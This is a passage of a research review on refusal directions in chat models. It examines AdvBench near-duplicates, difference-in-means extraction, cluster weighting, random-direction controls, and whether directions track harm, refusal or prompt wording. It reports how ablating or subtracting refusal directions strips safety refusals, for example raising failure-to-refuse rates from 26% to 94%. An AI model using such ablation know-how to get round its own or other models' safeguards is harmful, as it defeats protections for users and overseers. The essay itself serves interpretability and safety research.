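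Researchers kept using the older collections after Souly and colleagues criticised them. About a year later, *SafeInt* (2025) proposed a defence that changes a model's internal activity to resist jailbreaks. It was trained on 128 AdvBench instructions with jailbreak text added, another 128 harmful instructions from MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, and 128 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The test data also came from AdvBench and Alpaca, with 150 instructions from each.

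The training and test sets in *SafeInt* share no prompts, but the same request can appear in both, worded differently. AdvBench contains 24 requests for bomb-making instructions, so a random draw would put about six in the training set and seven in the test set.

By 2026, more than 5,700 papers had cited AdvBench, HarmBench or the main benchmarks derived from them, according to a count by Golchin and Wetter. Some of those papers criticise the benchmarks, and others may not have used them. Golchin and Wetter removed the near-duplicates from AdvBench before using it in their own experiments. The 207 prompts they kept would have been enough for the study by Arditi and colleagues, which needed 160 harmful prompts to compute and choose a direction.

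## What does repetition do to the extracted direction?

Researchers compute a refusal direction by averaging over prompts, so eight near-copies of one request count eight times. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, computes its direction from 450 AdvBench prompts and 450 Alpaca prompts. Golchin and Wetter found only 207 distinct groups of prompts in AdvBench, so at least 243 of any 450 must share a group with another prompt in the set.

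### Near-duplicates as weights

Sort the harmful prompts into clusters of near-duplicates. If cluster k contains n_k of the n prompts, its weight is w_k = n_k/n. Write μ_k for the cluster's average activation and b for the benign average. The harmful average is then

mean(harmful) = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + w_Kμ_K

The weights add up to 1, so b can be subtracted from each term:

r = w₁(μ₁ − b) + w₂(μ₂ − b) + … + w_K(μ_K − b)

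Each bracket is the direction researchers would get from one cluster alone, and r is the weighted average of these directions. Adding a near-duplicate hardly changes its cluster's average, but it raises that cluster's weight and lowers the others. The same happens if the benign prompts repeat one another.

A feature shared by every cluster enters r at full strength whatever the weights, while a feature specific to one cluster enters in proportion to that cluster's weight. Removing near-duplicates changes only the weights, so r would still contain any feature shared by the whole collection, such as AdvBench's imperative phrasing.

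### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, activations have three coordinates: a refusal part shared by all harmful requests, a part specific to topic A and a part specific to topic B. The average activation is (0, 0, 0) for benign prompts, (4, 3, 0) for prompts in cluster A and (4, 0, 3) for prompts in cluster B.

If half the extraction prompts come from each cluster, r = (4, 1.5, 1.5). Ablating this direction turns B's average into (0, −1.5, 1.5), which has none of the shared part. It also removes the shared part from A's average.

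If near-duplicates raise A's share to 90%, r becomes (4, 2.7, 0.3). Ablation subtracts r(r·x)/(r·r) from an activation x, and here r·r = 23.38. For B, r·x = 4 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 16.9, so ablation subtracts 0.72 of r and leaves (1.11, −1.95, 2.78). For A, r·x = 24.1, so it subtracts 1.03 of r and leaves (−0.12, 0.22, −0.31). Ablation therefore leaves more than a quarter of the shared part in B but almost nothing in A.

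| Share of prompts from A | r | Shared part left in A | Shared part left in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (4, 1.5, 1.5) | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | (4, 2.1, 0.9) | −0.20 | 0.48 |
| 90% | (4, 2.7, 0.3) | −0.12 | 1.11 |
| 100% | (4, 3, 0) | 0 | 1.44 |

If the model refuses whenever the shared part is above 1, ablation at a 90% share would end refusals on topic A but not on topic B. Researchers who tested only topic A would conclude that the direction fully controls refusal. Repetition can therefore make a direction look complete on its own topic even though it fails on others.

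This would be hard to detect from cosine similarity. The directions from the 50% and 90% mixtures have a cosine of 0.94, close to the 0.939 average that *RAS* (2026) reports between refusal directions from five prompt sets. A cosine that high therefore doesn't guarantee that two directions work equally well.

The example exaggerates the likely problem in one respect, because no cluster in AdvBench makes up 90% of the prompts. A more realistic case has one large cluster with weight w and spreads the remaining prompts thinly over many topics, so that their specific parts nearly cancel out of the average. With the same lengths of 4 and 3, ablation then leaves a fraction of about

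9w²/(16 + 9w²)

of the shared part in a topic that the extraction set does not cover. AdvBench's 24 requests for bomb-making instructions are 4.6% of the collection, and a cluster of that weight would leave about 0.1%. If all 234 prompts with a near-copy at 0.95 formed a single block, its weight would be 45% and it would leave about 10%. These percentages depend on the invented lengths, and doubling the length of the topic part has the same effect as doubling w. But the weight enters as a square, so a moderately repeated request does little damage. Serious distortion requires a very large cluster or a topic part that is large compared with the shared part.

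Arditi and colleagues' choice of validation prompts also gave some protection against repetition. They took all 32 harmful validation prompts from HarmBench, which is much less repetitive than AdvBench, and used no HarmBench prompts to compute the averages. A candidate direction that worked only on AdvBench's most repeated requests would have scored badly on HarmBench. Choosing a layer and token position cannot change the cluster weights, but it can favour a place in the model where the topic parts are small.

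### How many prompts is a repetitive sample worth?

Repetition also makes an average less certain than the number of prompts suggests. Survey statisticians have a correction for this, because people from the same household or village tend to give similar answers. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to a 1965 book by Leslie Kish. For n prompts in clusters of m, the effective sample size is

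n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. The effective number of prompts falls from n at ρ = 0, where prompts in the same cluster are no more alike than any others, to the number of clusters at ρ = 1, where prompts in the same cluster are identical. If 128 prompts come in clusters of eight with ρ = 0.8, the denominator is 1 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.6, so they count as about 19 independent prompts.

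*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that correcting for clusters of related questions made the standard errors of some model evaluations up to three times larger, which is equivalent to losing eight-ninths of the questions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same formula to harmful prompts written as families of paraphrases. Kaur also calculates that if a model produces harmful output on 1% of prompts, a test needs 299 independent prompts to have less than a 5% chance of seeing none. AdvBench has 520 prompts, but if each of its 207 groups behaves like a single prompt, that chance is about 12%.

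When clusters differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* suggests using the average size for m. That works poorly if one cluster is very large. A better value for m is the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen prompt belongs to, which is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by n. The two extreme arrangements of AdvBench's 234 near-copies show the difference, again with ρ = 0.8:

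| Arrangement of the 234 near-copies | Ordinary average cluster size | Cluster size for a random prompt | Effective size of all 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 pairs | 1.3 | 1.45 | 382 |
| One block | 1.8 | 106 | 6 |

Using the ordinary average for the single block would have given an effective size of about 315, which is far too high. AdvBench's real effective size lies between the extremes. Calculating it would require the size of each group and a measured value of ρ.

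A small effective sample may still be large enough to find a direction. If individual harmful activations typically lie about as far from their average as that average lies from the benign one, then, ignoring error in the benign average, 128 independent prompts would give a direction with a cosine similarity of about 0.996 to the true one, and 19 would give about 0.975. When *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* recomputed its directions for Gemma 2 9B from up to 128 refused prompts instead of 32, the refusal rates under steering changed by at most four percentage points, which is consistent with this estimate. Losing independent prompts is therefore probably a smaller problem than the distorted weights, which adding more prompts from the same source would not correct.

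### Precision and validity

Researchers often check the precision of a direction by recomputing it from random subsets of their prompts and seeing how closely the results agree. This check is useful, but repetitive prompts make the subsets similar to each other. The results can then agree closely even if the direction lacks validity, which is whether it captures what the researchers want to measure.

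*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computed vectors from random subsets of different sizes from many datasets and compared them with vectors computed from 500 samples. The more alike a dataset's activation differences were, the fewer samples its vector needed to stabilize, and the easier the dataset was to steer with. But repetition alone can also make activations similar, and a direction computed from near-duplicate prompts would stabilize just as quickly if it mostly represented their topic.

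Another flaw of splitting a collection into random halves is that a cluster of eight near-copies will have members in both halves more than 99% of the time, so the comparison is partly between copies of the same prompts. In the earlier example of 128 prompts in 16 clusters, with the same assumptions about spread, the two directions should have a cosine of about 0.997 if every cluster is divided evenly between the halves. If each cluster is kept whole in one half, the expected cosine is about 0.91. Only this second split tests whether the direction would stay similar if the topics changed.

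Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, used this kind of split for sentiment. They had 100 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on 25 topics, and kept all the messages on a topic in the same half. This split was still not enough to establish validity. In one model, for messages in Yoruba, the directions from the two halves had an average cosine of 0.943 at the layer where they agreed best. But the sentiment direction at that layer had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction that separates long messages from short ones. The directions from the two halves agreed because both reflected message length. Splitting by topic could not reveal this, since length varied within every topic.

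They also found the opposite case in another model, where directions for Yoruba from different topics had a cosine similarity of only 0.10, yet a classifier trained on the same layer still identified the sentiment of 62.5% of unseen messages, against 50% by chance. Telling two groups of prompts apart is therefore no substitute for checking whether the direction is stable.

Refusal directions usually change little when researchers extract them again from different samples of the same prompts. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), directions from random resamples of the prompts used by Arditi and colleagues mostly had cosines above 0.9. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, directions from small random draws had an average cosine of 0.96 with the direction from the whole pool they came from, but directions from that pool had an average cosine of only 0.70 with one from XSTest.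 High agreement within one source therefore shows that researchers have measured that source's contrast precisely, but not that another source would give the same contrast.

### What repetition cannot do

Repeating a prompt can change which direction researchers extract, but not how the model uses that direction. If r represented only a topic or writing style that played no part in refusal, the model would still refuse after r was ablated. So if ablating r reduces refusals on separate test prompts, that is still evidence that r affects refusal, unless ablating almost any direction would have the same effect.

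Researchers can test that exception with a random-direction control, in which they apply the same intervention to a randomly generated direction and check whether refusals change. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using chat models with about a billion parameters. Across twelve models, ablating each model's own refusal direction raised the average share of harmful prompts it failed to refuse from 26% to 94%. In the three models also tested with a random direction, ablating that direction changed the share by at most 2.5 percentage points.

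Other studies mostly agree, with some exceptions. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) removed up to ten random directions from Qwen 3 8B and 14B without changing their refusal rates. But in Qwen 3 1.7B, removing random directions raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 22% to 45%. Removing the difference in means raised it to 80%, so part of that increase could come from general disruption.

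*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested whether models can tell their own answers from answers that someone else began for them. Ablating the refusal direction largely removed this ability in several models, and in four of them it did so more than ablating any of ten random directions. In Qwen3-14B, however, ablating a random direction had a comparable effect. Without the random directions as a control, researchers could have wrongly concluded that the ability depended specifically on the refusal direction in that model too.

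Steering experiments also need the random-direction control, because adding any large enough vector can disrupt a model. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a direction that makes models decline to answer, and found no systematic change from random directions at the same strengths. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found no effect from three random directions at modest strength, but at a very large strength, one of the three made refusals partly collapse.

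For ablation, a random direction is a rather easy control to beat because it is nearly perpendicular to most activations, so ablating it removes very little. A refusal direction usually accounts for much more of the activation, so the two ablations differ in size as well as in direction. A harder control would use a direction along which activations vary substantially, such as the difference in mean activations between benign prompts on two topics. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* included a related control for steering, a direction that a classifier learned from shuffled labels, which also had no effect at modest strength.

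None of these controls can detect distorted cluster weights. The direction (4, 2.7, 0.3) in the worked example would easily outperform a random one because it contains a large part of what the model uses to refuse, but it would still fail on topic B. Random-direction controls support the claim that a refusal direction exists, but they provide little evidence about its scope.

### Has anyone removed the duplicates?

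No published study appears to have removed the near-duplicates from AdvBench, extracted the refusal direction again and compared the two directions, so the effect of the repetition is unmeasured.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) combined AdvBench with prompts from four other benchmarks and removed those that appeared in more than one, which reduced the total from 1,973 to 1,946. Even if all 27 removed prompts came from AdvBench, 493 of its 520 would remain, far more than the 207 that Golchin and Wetter kept. The filter therefore evidently left most of the repetition within AdvBench.

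Chang and colleagues removed more instructions. They dropped 143 of their 720 harmful instructions, which came from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, because they matched or substantially overlapped with a test prompt. They did not remove instructions that resembled one another. Still, their result is the best indirect evidence that the repetition does limited harm. Ablating the directions extracted from these three older collections ended most refusals on 1,240 harmful prompts from newer and more varied benchmarks, such as SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT. A direction that worked only on the most common kinds of request in AdvBench could not have done this. But the models were small, and ablation could have worked poorly on one topic without much effect on the average over 1,240 prompts.

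Researchers could test the effect of repetition directly, with little compute, by averaging the activations within each group of near-duplicates and then averaging the groups. This would give every group the same weight without discarding any prompts. They could then compare this direction with the ordinary one on varied test prompts, topic by topic. If they instead kept one prompt from each of the 207 groups, they would need to compare the resulting direction with one from 207 randomly chosen AdvBench prompts, so that a difference in sample size could not explain the result. Based on the group weights, the equally weighted and ordinary directions would probably perform similarly unless a few groups are very large.

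## Does the direction represent refusal, harmfulness or the wording of the prompts?

Removing near-duplicates would not remove features that nearly all the harmful prompts share and the benign ones lack. AdvBench and Alpaca differ in several features of this kind, and the model's response is only one of them:

| Feature | AdvBench | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Model's usual response | Refusal | Answer |
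| Harm | Nearly all requests are harmful | Nearly all are harmless |
| Topic | Often fraud, hacking or other crime | Everyday tasks and general knowledge |
| Triggering cues | Common | Rare |
| Sentence form | Always a command | Commands and some questions |
| Length | One sentence | More varied |
| Writer | An uncensored Vicuna model | An OpenAI model |

The difference in means includes all of these. Suppose an activation is roughly a sum of feature vectors d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by how strongly the prompt has that feature. If feature j has average strength a_j in the harmful set and b_j in the benign set, then

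r = (a₁ − b₁)d₁ + (a₂ − b₂)d₂ + …

A feature drops out of r only if its average strength is the same in both sets.

Suppose the average activation for harmful prompts exceeds the average for benign ones by 3 along a refusal feature and by 4 along a perpendicular wording feature. The difference between the averages is then r = (3, 4), and the unit vector in that direction is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A harmless prompt with alarming words, which the model answers, might match the benign average in refusal and exceed it by 4 in wording, so its component along r̂ is 3.2 higher than the benign average. A harmful request in neutral words, which the model refuses, might exceed the benign average by 3 in refusal and match it in wording, so its component is only 1.8 higher. Anyone using r to detect refusals would rank the answered prompt above the refused one.

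Ablation shows that r affects refusal, but wording can affect refusal too. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that Llama 3 refused an XSTest prompt asking for the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company", probably because of the word "sever". If a model refuses partly because of such words, a direction that represents those words could affect refusal without representing harm or the decision to refuse.

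### Probes that learn wording

Some of the clearest evidence that wording can dominate comes from probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from benign ones in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections used in training. The team then trained probes on benign prompts from Alpaca and malicious prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on AdvBench. The best probe classified 43% of AdvBench's prompts as malicious, and the worst classified 0.4%.

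Random guessing would have caught about half, so the probes had probably learned a feature that AdvBench shares with the benign prompts. Sentence form is a likely candidate, because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench and most of Alpaca consist of commands.

Wang and colleagues tested the role of sentence form more directly. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping its grammar and length. A request about making a weapon, for example, might become one about making bread. Probes trained on the original AdvBench prompts still flagged 71% to 79% of the harmless versions as malicious. GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions to change their sentence form. For probes trained with Alpaca as the benign set, the share flagged fell to 17% for Gemma and to 4% or less for the other two models. Some of this drop may have come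 from GPT-4o's general style, since an OpenAI model also wrote Alpaca.

Vocabulary also affected the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. These prompts use words that often appear in unsafe ones. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually separated the original collections with more than 95% accuracy. Probes that used activations from a model's first layer, where the model has done little processing, were 94% to 98% accurate.

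The models contained better information about harm than the probes used. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether prompts were safe, the models correctly classified at least 99% of AdvBench and 96% of HarmBench.

These results apply only partly to refusal directions. If wording alone separates the training prompts, a probe can be trained without using harm at all, whereas the difference in means includes every feature in proportion to its average difference between the two sets of prompts. The team didn't intervene on the models, so the experiments can't show which features cause refusals. Some of the harmless versions may also have been odd sentences, because the team told GPT-4o to choose innocent words that sounded or looked like the originals.

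### Two directions from two token positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues tried to separate harmfulness from refusal in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B by comparing activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last formatting token before the model's reply. The model can draw on the whole request at either token. The team suspected that the formatting tokens mattered for refusal because the models refused fewer AdvBench prompts without them.

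To tell harmfulness from refusal, the team studied two kinds of exceptions, harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At each position, they averaged the activations separately for refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. They then used cosine similarity to see which average the exceptions were closer to.

At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful requests it refused, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless requests it answered. At the last formatting token, both kinds of request were instead closer to those that got the same response from the model, whether an answer or a refusal.

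The pattern at the instruction token could partly reflect where the prompts came from. The refused harmful requests came from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and the answered harmful ones came from these two collections and SORRY-Bench, which also consists of commands. All the refused harmless requests came from XSTest, as did some of the answered harmless ones. Grouping by source would therefore look much like grouping by harm. But source cannot explain the pattern at the formatting token, where prompts from the same collections grouped by whether the model refused them.

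The team then extracted one direction at each position:

harmfulness direction = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless), at the last instruction token

refusal direction = mean(refused) − mean(answered), at the last formatting token

Despite their different names, the two directions came from largely the same prompts. The team mainly contrasted AdvBench and JailbreakBench requests that the model refused with Alpaca and XSTest requests that it answered. The directions therefore differ mainly in the token where the team recorded the activations.

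Even so, their average cosine similarity was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. If the model encoded the wording differences between the two sets in the same way at both tokens, those differences would appear in both directions and raise the cosine similarity. The low value suggests that little wording information is encoded the same way at both tokens, although the model could still encode the same information differently at each.

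Topic also seems to matter less at the formatting token. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different types of harm in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hateful and violent requests had an average cosine of 0.60 with the harmfulness directions for other types. For the refusal direction, the average was 0.89. This is reassuring because researchers usually take refusal directions from the formatting tokens.

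### What the two directions do

Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to 94% at its most effective layer, and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models use the harmfulness signal when deciding whether to refuse, but that the signal alone is sometimes not enough to cause a refusal.

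Both directions can cause refusals, so an ordinary steering test cannot show what each one represents. The team therefore designed a task in which the model should say yes when it perceives more harm. After each instruction, they added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless instruction, such as one asking how to kill the lights in a room, the normal answer is "No". Steering should change that answer to "Certainly" if it makes the model treat the instruction as harmful, but should leave it at "No" if it only makes the model more inclined to decline.

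The two directions had opposite effects:

| Instruction | Normal answer | Change to the activations | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Add the harmfulness direction | Often changes to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | No | Add the refusal direction | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Often changes to "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract the refusal direction | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

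Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless instructions also tended to produce "Certainly", which in this task means calling the request harmful. Subtracting a direction that represented harm should have made that answer less likely. The refusal direction therefore seems to control something closer to saying no than to judging harm.

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues describe a flaw in this comparison. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every input token, including the formatting tokens just before the answer. When they added the refusal direction only to the instruction, it had almost no effect. The interventions therefore differed in location as well as direction, and changing the activations just before the answer influences a "No" more directly.

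In a further experiment that addresses part of this problem, the team extracted directions at several tokens and added each one to the same tokens, those before the question. In Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the last instruction token changed the most answers on harmless instructions. So its stronger effect on judgements of harm doesn't depend on where the team applied it.

The task still cannot show that the harmfulness direction represents harm in general. AdvBench's requests are full of crime and alarming words, so adding the direction might make the model answer "Certainly" because it processes the instruction as if it were about crime, rather than harm in general. In Qwen2, reversing the direction for hateful and violent requests changed the answer to "No" on all test requests of that type at the best layer, but reversing the direction for political campaigning changed only 32%.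 These directions are therefore at least partly specific to one type of harm.

Zhao and colleagues also found that their measure of harmfulness transferred poorly to other kinds of text. As a detector, it labels a prompt harmful if the prompt's activations at the last instruction token are closer to the average for harmful prompts than to the average for harmless ones. On an OpenAI moderation dataset, whose texts are mostly not clear instructions, the Qwen2 detector caught between 20% and 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. After the team added a small number of harmful examples from that dataset to the harmful average, the detector caught between 83% and 95%. The original average evidently depended a good deal on the kinds of prompts used to compute it.

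### Crossing harm with refusal

In an appendix to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues sorted prompts for Gemma 2 9B into four groups, by whether the prompt was harmful or benign and whether the model refused or answered it, and compared the groups at a single position. The usual refusal direction comes from contrasting refused harmful prompts with answered benign ones, which differ in both harm and response. Contrasting refused with answered prompts within the benign group keeps the harm label fixed.

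These two contrasts were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.10. It is tempting to conclude that the usual direction mostly represents harm. Suppose harm always adds a vector h to an activation and refusal always adds a vector f. The usual contrast is then h + f, and the benign contrast is f. If h and f are perpendicular, the cosine between the two contrasts is

|f| / √(|h|² + |f|²)

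For this to equal 0.10, h must be about ten times as long as f.

But under this model, refused and answered harmful prompts also differ by f. The harmful and benign versions of the refused-minus-answered contrast should then have a cosine near 1, but Joad and colleagues measured about 0.28. The harmful version should have a cosine of only 0.10 with the usual direction, but they measured about 0.47. A single refusal vector that adds equally to harmful and benign prompts therefore doesn't fit the data, and we can't use the low cosine to work out how much of the usual direction is harm.

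The team repeated the comparison using reference directions from XSTest. Each number below is an average cosine with a direction from the team's main collection:

| Reference direction from XSTest | Usual direction | Benign refused minus benign answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful refused minus benign answered | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Harmful refused minus harmful answered | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Benign refused minus benign answered | 0.53 | 0.15 |

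Surprisingly, the bottom row shows that the direction for benign refusals in XSTest was much closer to the usual direction than to the direction for benign refusals in the main collection. The value of 0.10 may therefore depend heavily on which benign requests the model refused.

The team also lists only 32 benign refusals in its XSTest data, and it computed the reference direction in the bottom row from 23. Random variation is probably not the main problem, because repeated estimates of the benign-refusal direction had an average cosine of 0.77 with one another. The greater risk is that such a small set of prompts may share a topic, a word or a style of response that isn't typical of benign refusals. XSTest's refused prompts also contain words that sound unsafe, so the 0.53 could come from refusal, that wording or both.

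Some of the benign refusals may not be refusals in the usual sense. Joad and colleagues identified refusals with a classifier called WildGuard, which they checked against three human annotators on 450 XSTest responses. The annotators disagreed among themselves on 49 of these. In one of the 49, the model responded to a request for a restaurant suggestion by asking what food the user's friend liked, and WildGuard counted this as a refusal. If many of the benign refusals are like this, the benign contrast partly measures requests for clarification.

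The comparison is therefore evidence that the usual direction doesn't represent whatever all refusals have in common, but not that it represents harm instead of refusal. The difference between refused and answered harmful prompts had a cosine of 0.47 with the usual direction, so the usual direction probably contains something related to the model's response. But the harmful prompts a model answers may also be milder or less explicit than those it refuses, which could account for some of the overlap. These results are also only angles between directions, and the team did not test whether adding the benign-refusal direction from this appendix causes refusals.

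### Would matched benign prompts help?

One remedy is to give each harmful prompt a benign partner on the same topic. *Membrane* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, calls this the established method in tests of over-refusal and cites XSTest and OR-Bench. It used the benign partners that come with AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents. HarmBench has none, so the researchers had a language model write them.

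Matching the topics of harmful and harmless prompts removes one difference but can introduce others. *The Safety Operator* (2026) expanded JailbreakBench's 100 pairs with 200 pairs written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers avoided harmless prompts that ask how to prevent a harm, because models easily classify the protective wording as safe and almost never refuse such requests. If all the harmless prompts contained words such as "prevent" and "security measures", the difference in means would partly reflect the absence of those words from the harmful prompts. The researchers instead used educational, ambiguous or narrative requests, but these also have recognisable styles.

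In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa tested the effect of matching the sentence form of harmful and harmless prompts. They kept the sentence frame of each AdvBench prompt and replaced the harmful action and its object with harmless ones from Alpaca, so a request for a tutorial on a crime might become one for a tutorial on planning a week's meals. They computed one direction from 64 of these pairs and another from 64 pairs of unrelated AdvBench and Alpaca prompts. When they steered Qwen3-4B with vectors of equal length, the direction from matched sentences had the larger effect.

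We should expect this if matching removes irrelevant differences. In the earlier example, where r = (3, 4), the refusal component of the unit vector was 0.6. If matching halves the wording difference, r becomes (3, 2) and that component rises to 0.83. A vector of the same length then changes the refusal feature about 39% more.

The advantage may be smaller on ordinary prompts, because the researchers tested both directions on pairs built the same way as the matched extraction set. They used only small models and didn't test ablation. Their pairs also match in sentence form but not in topic, such as a crime and a meal plan, so the direction can still include topic and triggering cues.

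Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa describe a peer-reviewed study in which Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals over safety with refusals over missing knowledge, using groups of four prompts that shared a sentence frame. The directions for the two types of refusal had a large component in common, and the parts specific to each type appeared mainly in late layers. Differences in sentence form therefore cannot be the only reason that contrasts between refused and answered prompts produce consistent directions.

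Evidence on how topic matching affects ablation is limited. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) found matched contrasts ineffective, but it tested one 2-billion-parameter model with an unusual architecture and used only ten test prompts per setting.

Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompts used to compute a direction so that each kept its topic but called for a different type of refusal, such as "I'm not able to do that" instead of "that would be harmful". They then recomputed the direction and steered Gemma 2 9B with it on 50 harmful prompts. One rewrite raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limited abilities from 6 to 26. Three others, meant to produce more safety refusals, raised those from 26 to between 30 and 33. Two more had no clear effect.

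The researchers conclude that their directions mainly track the reason for refusing rather than the topic. The rise from 6 to 26 supports this, but the increases of four to seven responses out of 50 are weak evidence. Rewriting a prompt to call for a different kind of refusal also changes its wording, so the test separates the reason for refusing from the topic but not from the wording.

Matching also cannot separate harm from refusal unless the pairs include some of the exceptions that Zhao and colleagues studied, such as harmless prompts that a model refuses. These exceptions become rarer as developers train models to refuse more accurately, but difficult pairs can supply some of them. In *The Safety Operator*, models refused about 18% to 20% of the harmless prompts. At that rate, a few hundred pairs could provide more refusals of harmless prompts than the 23 to 32 that Joad and colleagues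 got from XSTest.

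## Does a direction found on one kind of request work on others?

Most published refusal directions are computed from harmful requests alone, although chat models also refuse requests for other reasons. If one direction controls refusal in general, a direction computed from one kind of refused request should also work on the others. Joad and colleagues tested this with their eleven categories.

### The eleven prompt sets

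The team took its prompts from SORRY-Bench, XSTest, WildGuardMix, and CoCoNot. WildGuardMix is a large set of prompts with safety labels. CoCoNot contains requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out, many of them harmless.

| Collection | Kinds of request that a model should decline |
|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | A general mixture of harmful requests |
| SORRY-Bench | Hate speech, help with crimes, potentially inappropriate topics, professional advice |
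| CoCoNot | Harmful, incomplete, unsupported, indeterminate, humanizing |
| XSTest | Unsafe requests |

Unsupported requests ask for something the model is unable to do, indeterminate ones have no knowable answer, and humanizing ones treat the model as a person with a body or a past. Joad and colleagues label the XSTest set "over-refusal", which is confusing because its direction comes from contrasting unsafe prompts with safe ones that resemble them, not from mistaken refusals.

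Each direction is the difference in means between 32 refused and 32 benign prompts. WildGuardMix and XSTest include their own benign prompts. The team paired the nine sets from the other two collections, which have none, with benign prompts from WildGuardMix.

The main models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, with a smaller Qwen model added for ablation. The WildGuard classifier again detected refusals. In the earlier check, it matched the human annotators in 96.3% of the cases where they agreed with one another, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching.

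Joad and colleagues took all of each model's directions from one fixed layer and token position. This makes the angles between directions easier to interpret, but they did not use a selection step like that of Arditi and colleagues to find the layer and position that work best for each prompt set.

### How similar are the directions?

Within a category, the directions hardly change from sample to sample. When the team drew several sets of 32 from one category of Gemma's prompts, the resulting directions had average cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99 with one another. Some of this agreement comes from overlap between the sets. The hate speech pool held only 47 usable prompts, so any two sets of 32 must share at least 17. But WildGuardMix, with a much larger pool, also reached 0.98.

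Between categories, the cosines were often 0.4 to 0.6, and they ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large. The directions fall into two groups, one for the seven safety categories and one for the four CoCoNot categories that don't concern harm. Averaging the team's cosines within and between these groups gives:

| Pair of directions | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Two safety categories | 0.71 |
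| Two non-safety categories | 0.64 |
| One safety and one non-safety category | 0.42 |

The directions for the three SORRY-Bench categories of hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics had cosines of 0.81 to 0.92 with one another. Zhao and colleagues found similar cosines between refusal directions from different types of harm in Qwen2.

The cosine of 0.42 is doubtful evidence that safety and non-safety refusals share a general refusal signal, because researchers subtracted the same benign average to compute both directions. Suppose the averages for two categories and for the benign prompts are all equally far from one another. They then form an equilateral triangle, and the directions from the benign average to the other two meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.5. Two categories with nothing special in common could therefore produce a cosine of about 0.5 from the shared subtraction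 alone.

A direction from CoCoNot or SORRY-Bench also includes whatever distinguishes that collection from WildGuardMix, such as style or typical length, and two such directions may share part of that difference. The team's cosines are consistent with this. The WildGuardMix and XSTest directions, whose refused and benign prompts come from the same collection, have an average cosine of 0.18 with the four non-safety directions. The average is 0.51 for the five safety directions whose benign prompts come from a different collection.

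Joad and colleagues point out that the two groups do not match the source collections, since CoCoNot's harmful requests fall in the same group as the other safety sets, so source cannot explain everything. They also used a language model to label the subject of every refused prompt, and found that each category covers many subjects. But categories can cover the same subjects in very different proportions, so subject could still account for some of the angles between directions.

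A better test of whether different refusals share a direction pairs each refused prompt with its own benign prompt. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, the comparison of safety and knowledge refusals mentioned in the previous section. They used 213 groups of four prompts and found that the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models.

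Those figures somewhat overstate the agreement between the two directions, because Son and colleagues report the layer where it was highest. They are still well above 0.5, and shared sentence frames should largely cancel when each prompt is paired with one that has the same frame. So the two directions probably do share a component, and Joad and colleagues' cosines are a poor measure of its size.

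### Steering works with almost any of them

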